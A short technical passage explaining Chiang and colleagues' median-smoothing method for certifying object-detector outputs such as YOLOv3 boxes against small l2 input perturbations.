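Chiang and colleagues developed the method for object detectors, which return a list of labeled boxes. They treat each box's four coordinates and label as five numbers and bound each one separately. A detector may list the same objects in a different order for each noisy copy, which would mix values from different objects in the same median, so they first group the boxes by label or location and sort them within each group. A box is certified if its label cannot change and even the worst box within the bounds overlaps the true box enough. The method works with existing detectors such as YOLOv3 without retraining,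 though the published examples cover only perturbations with an ℓ2 length below 0.36.
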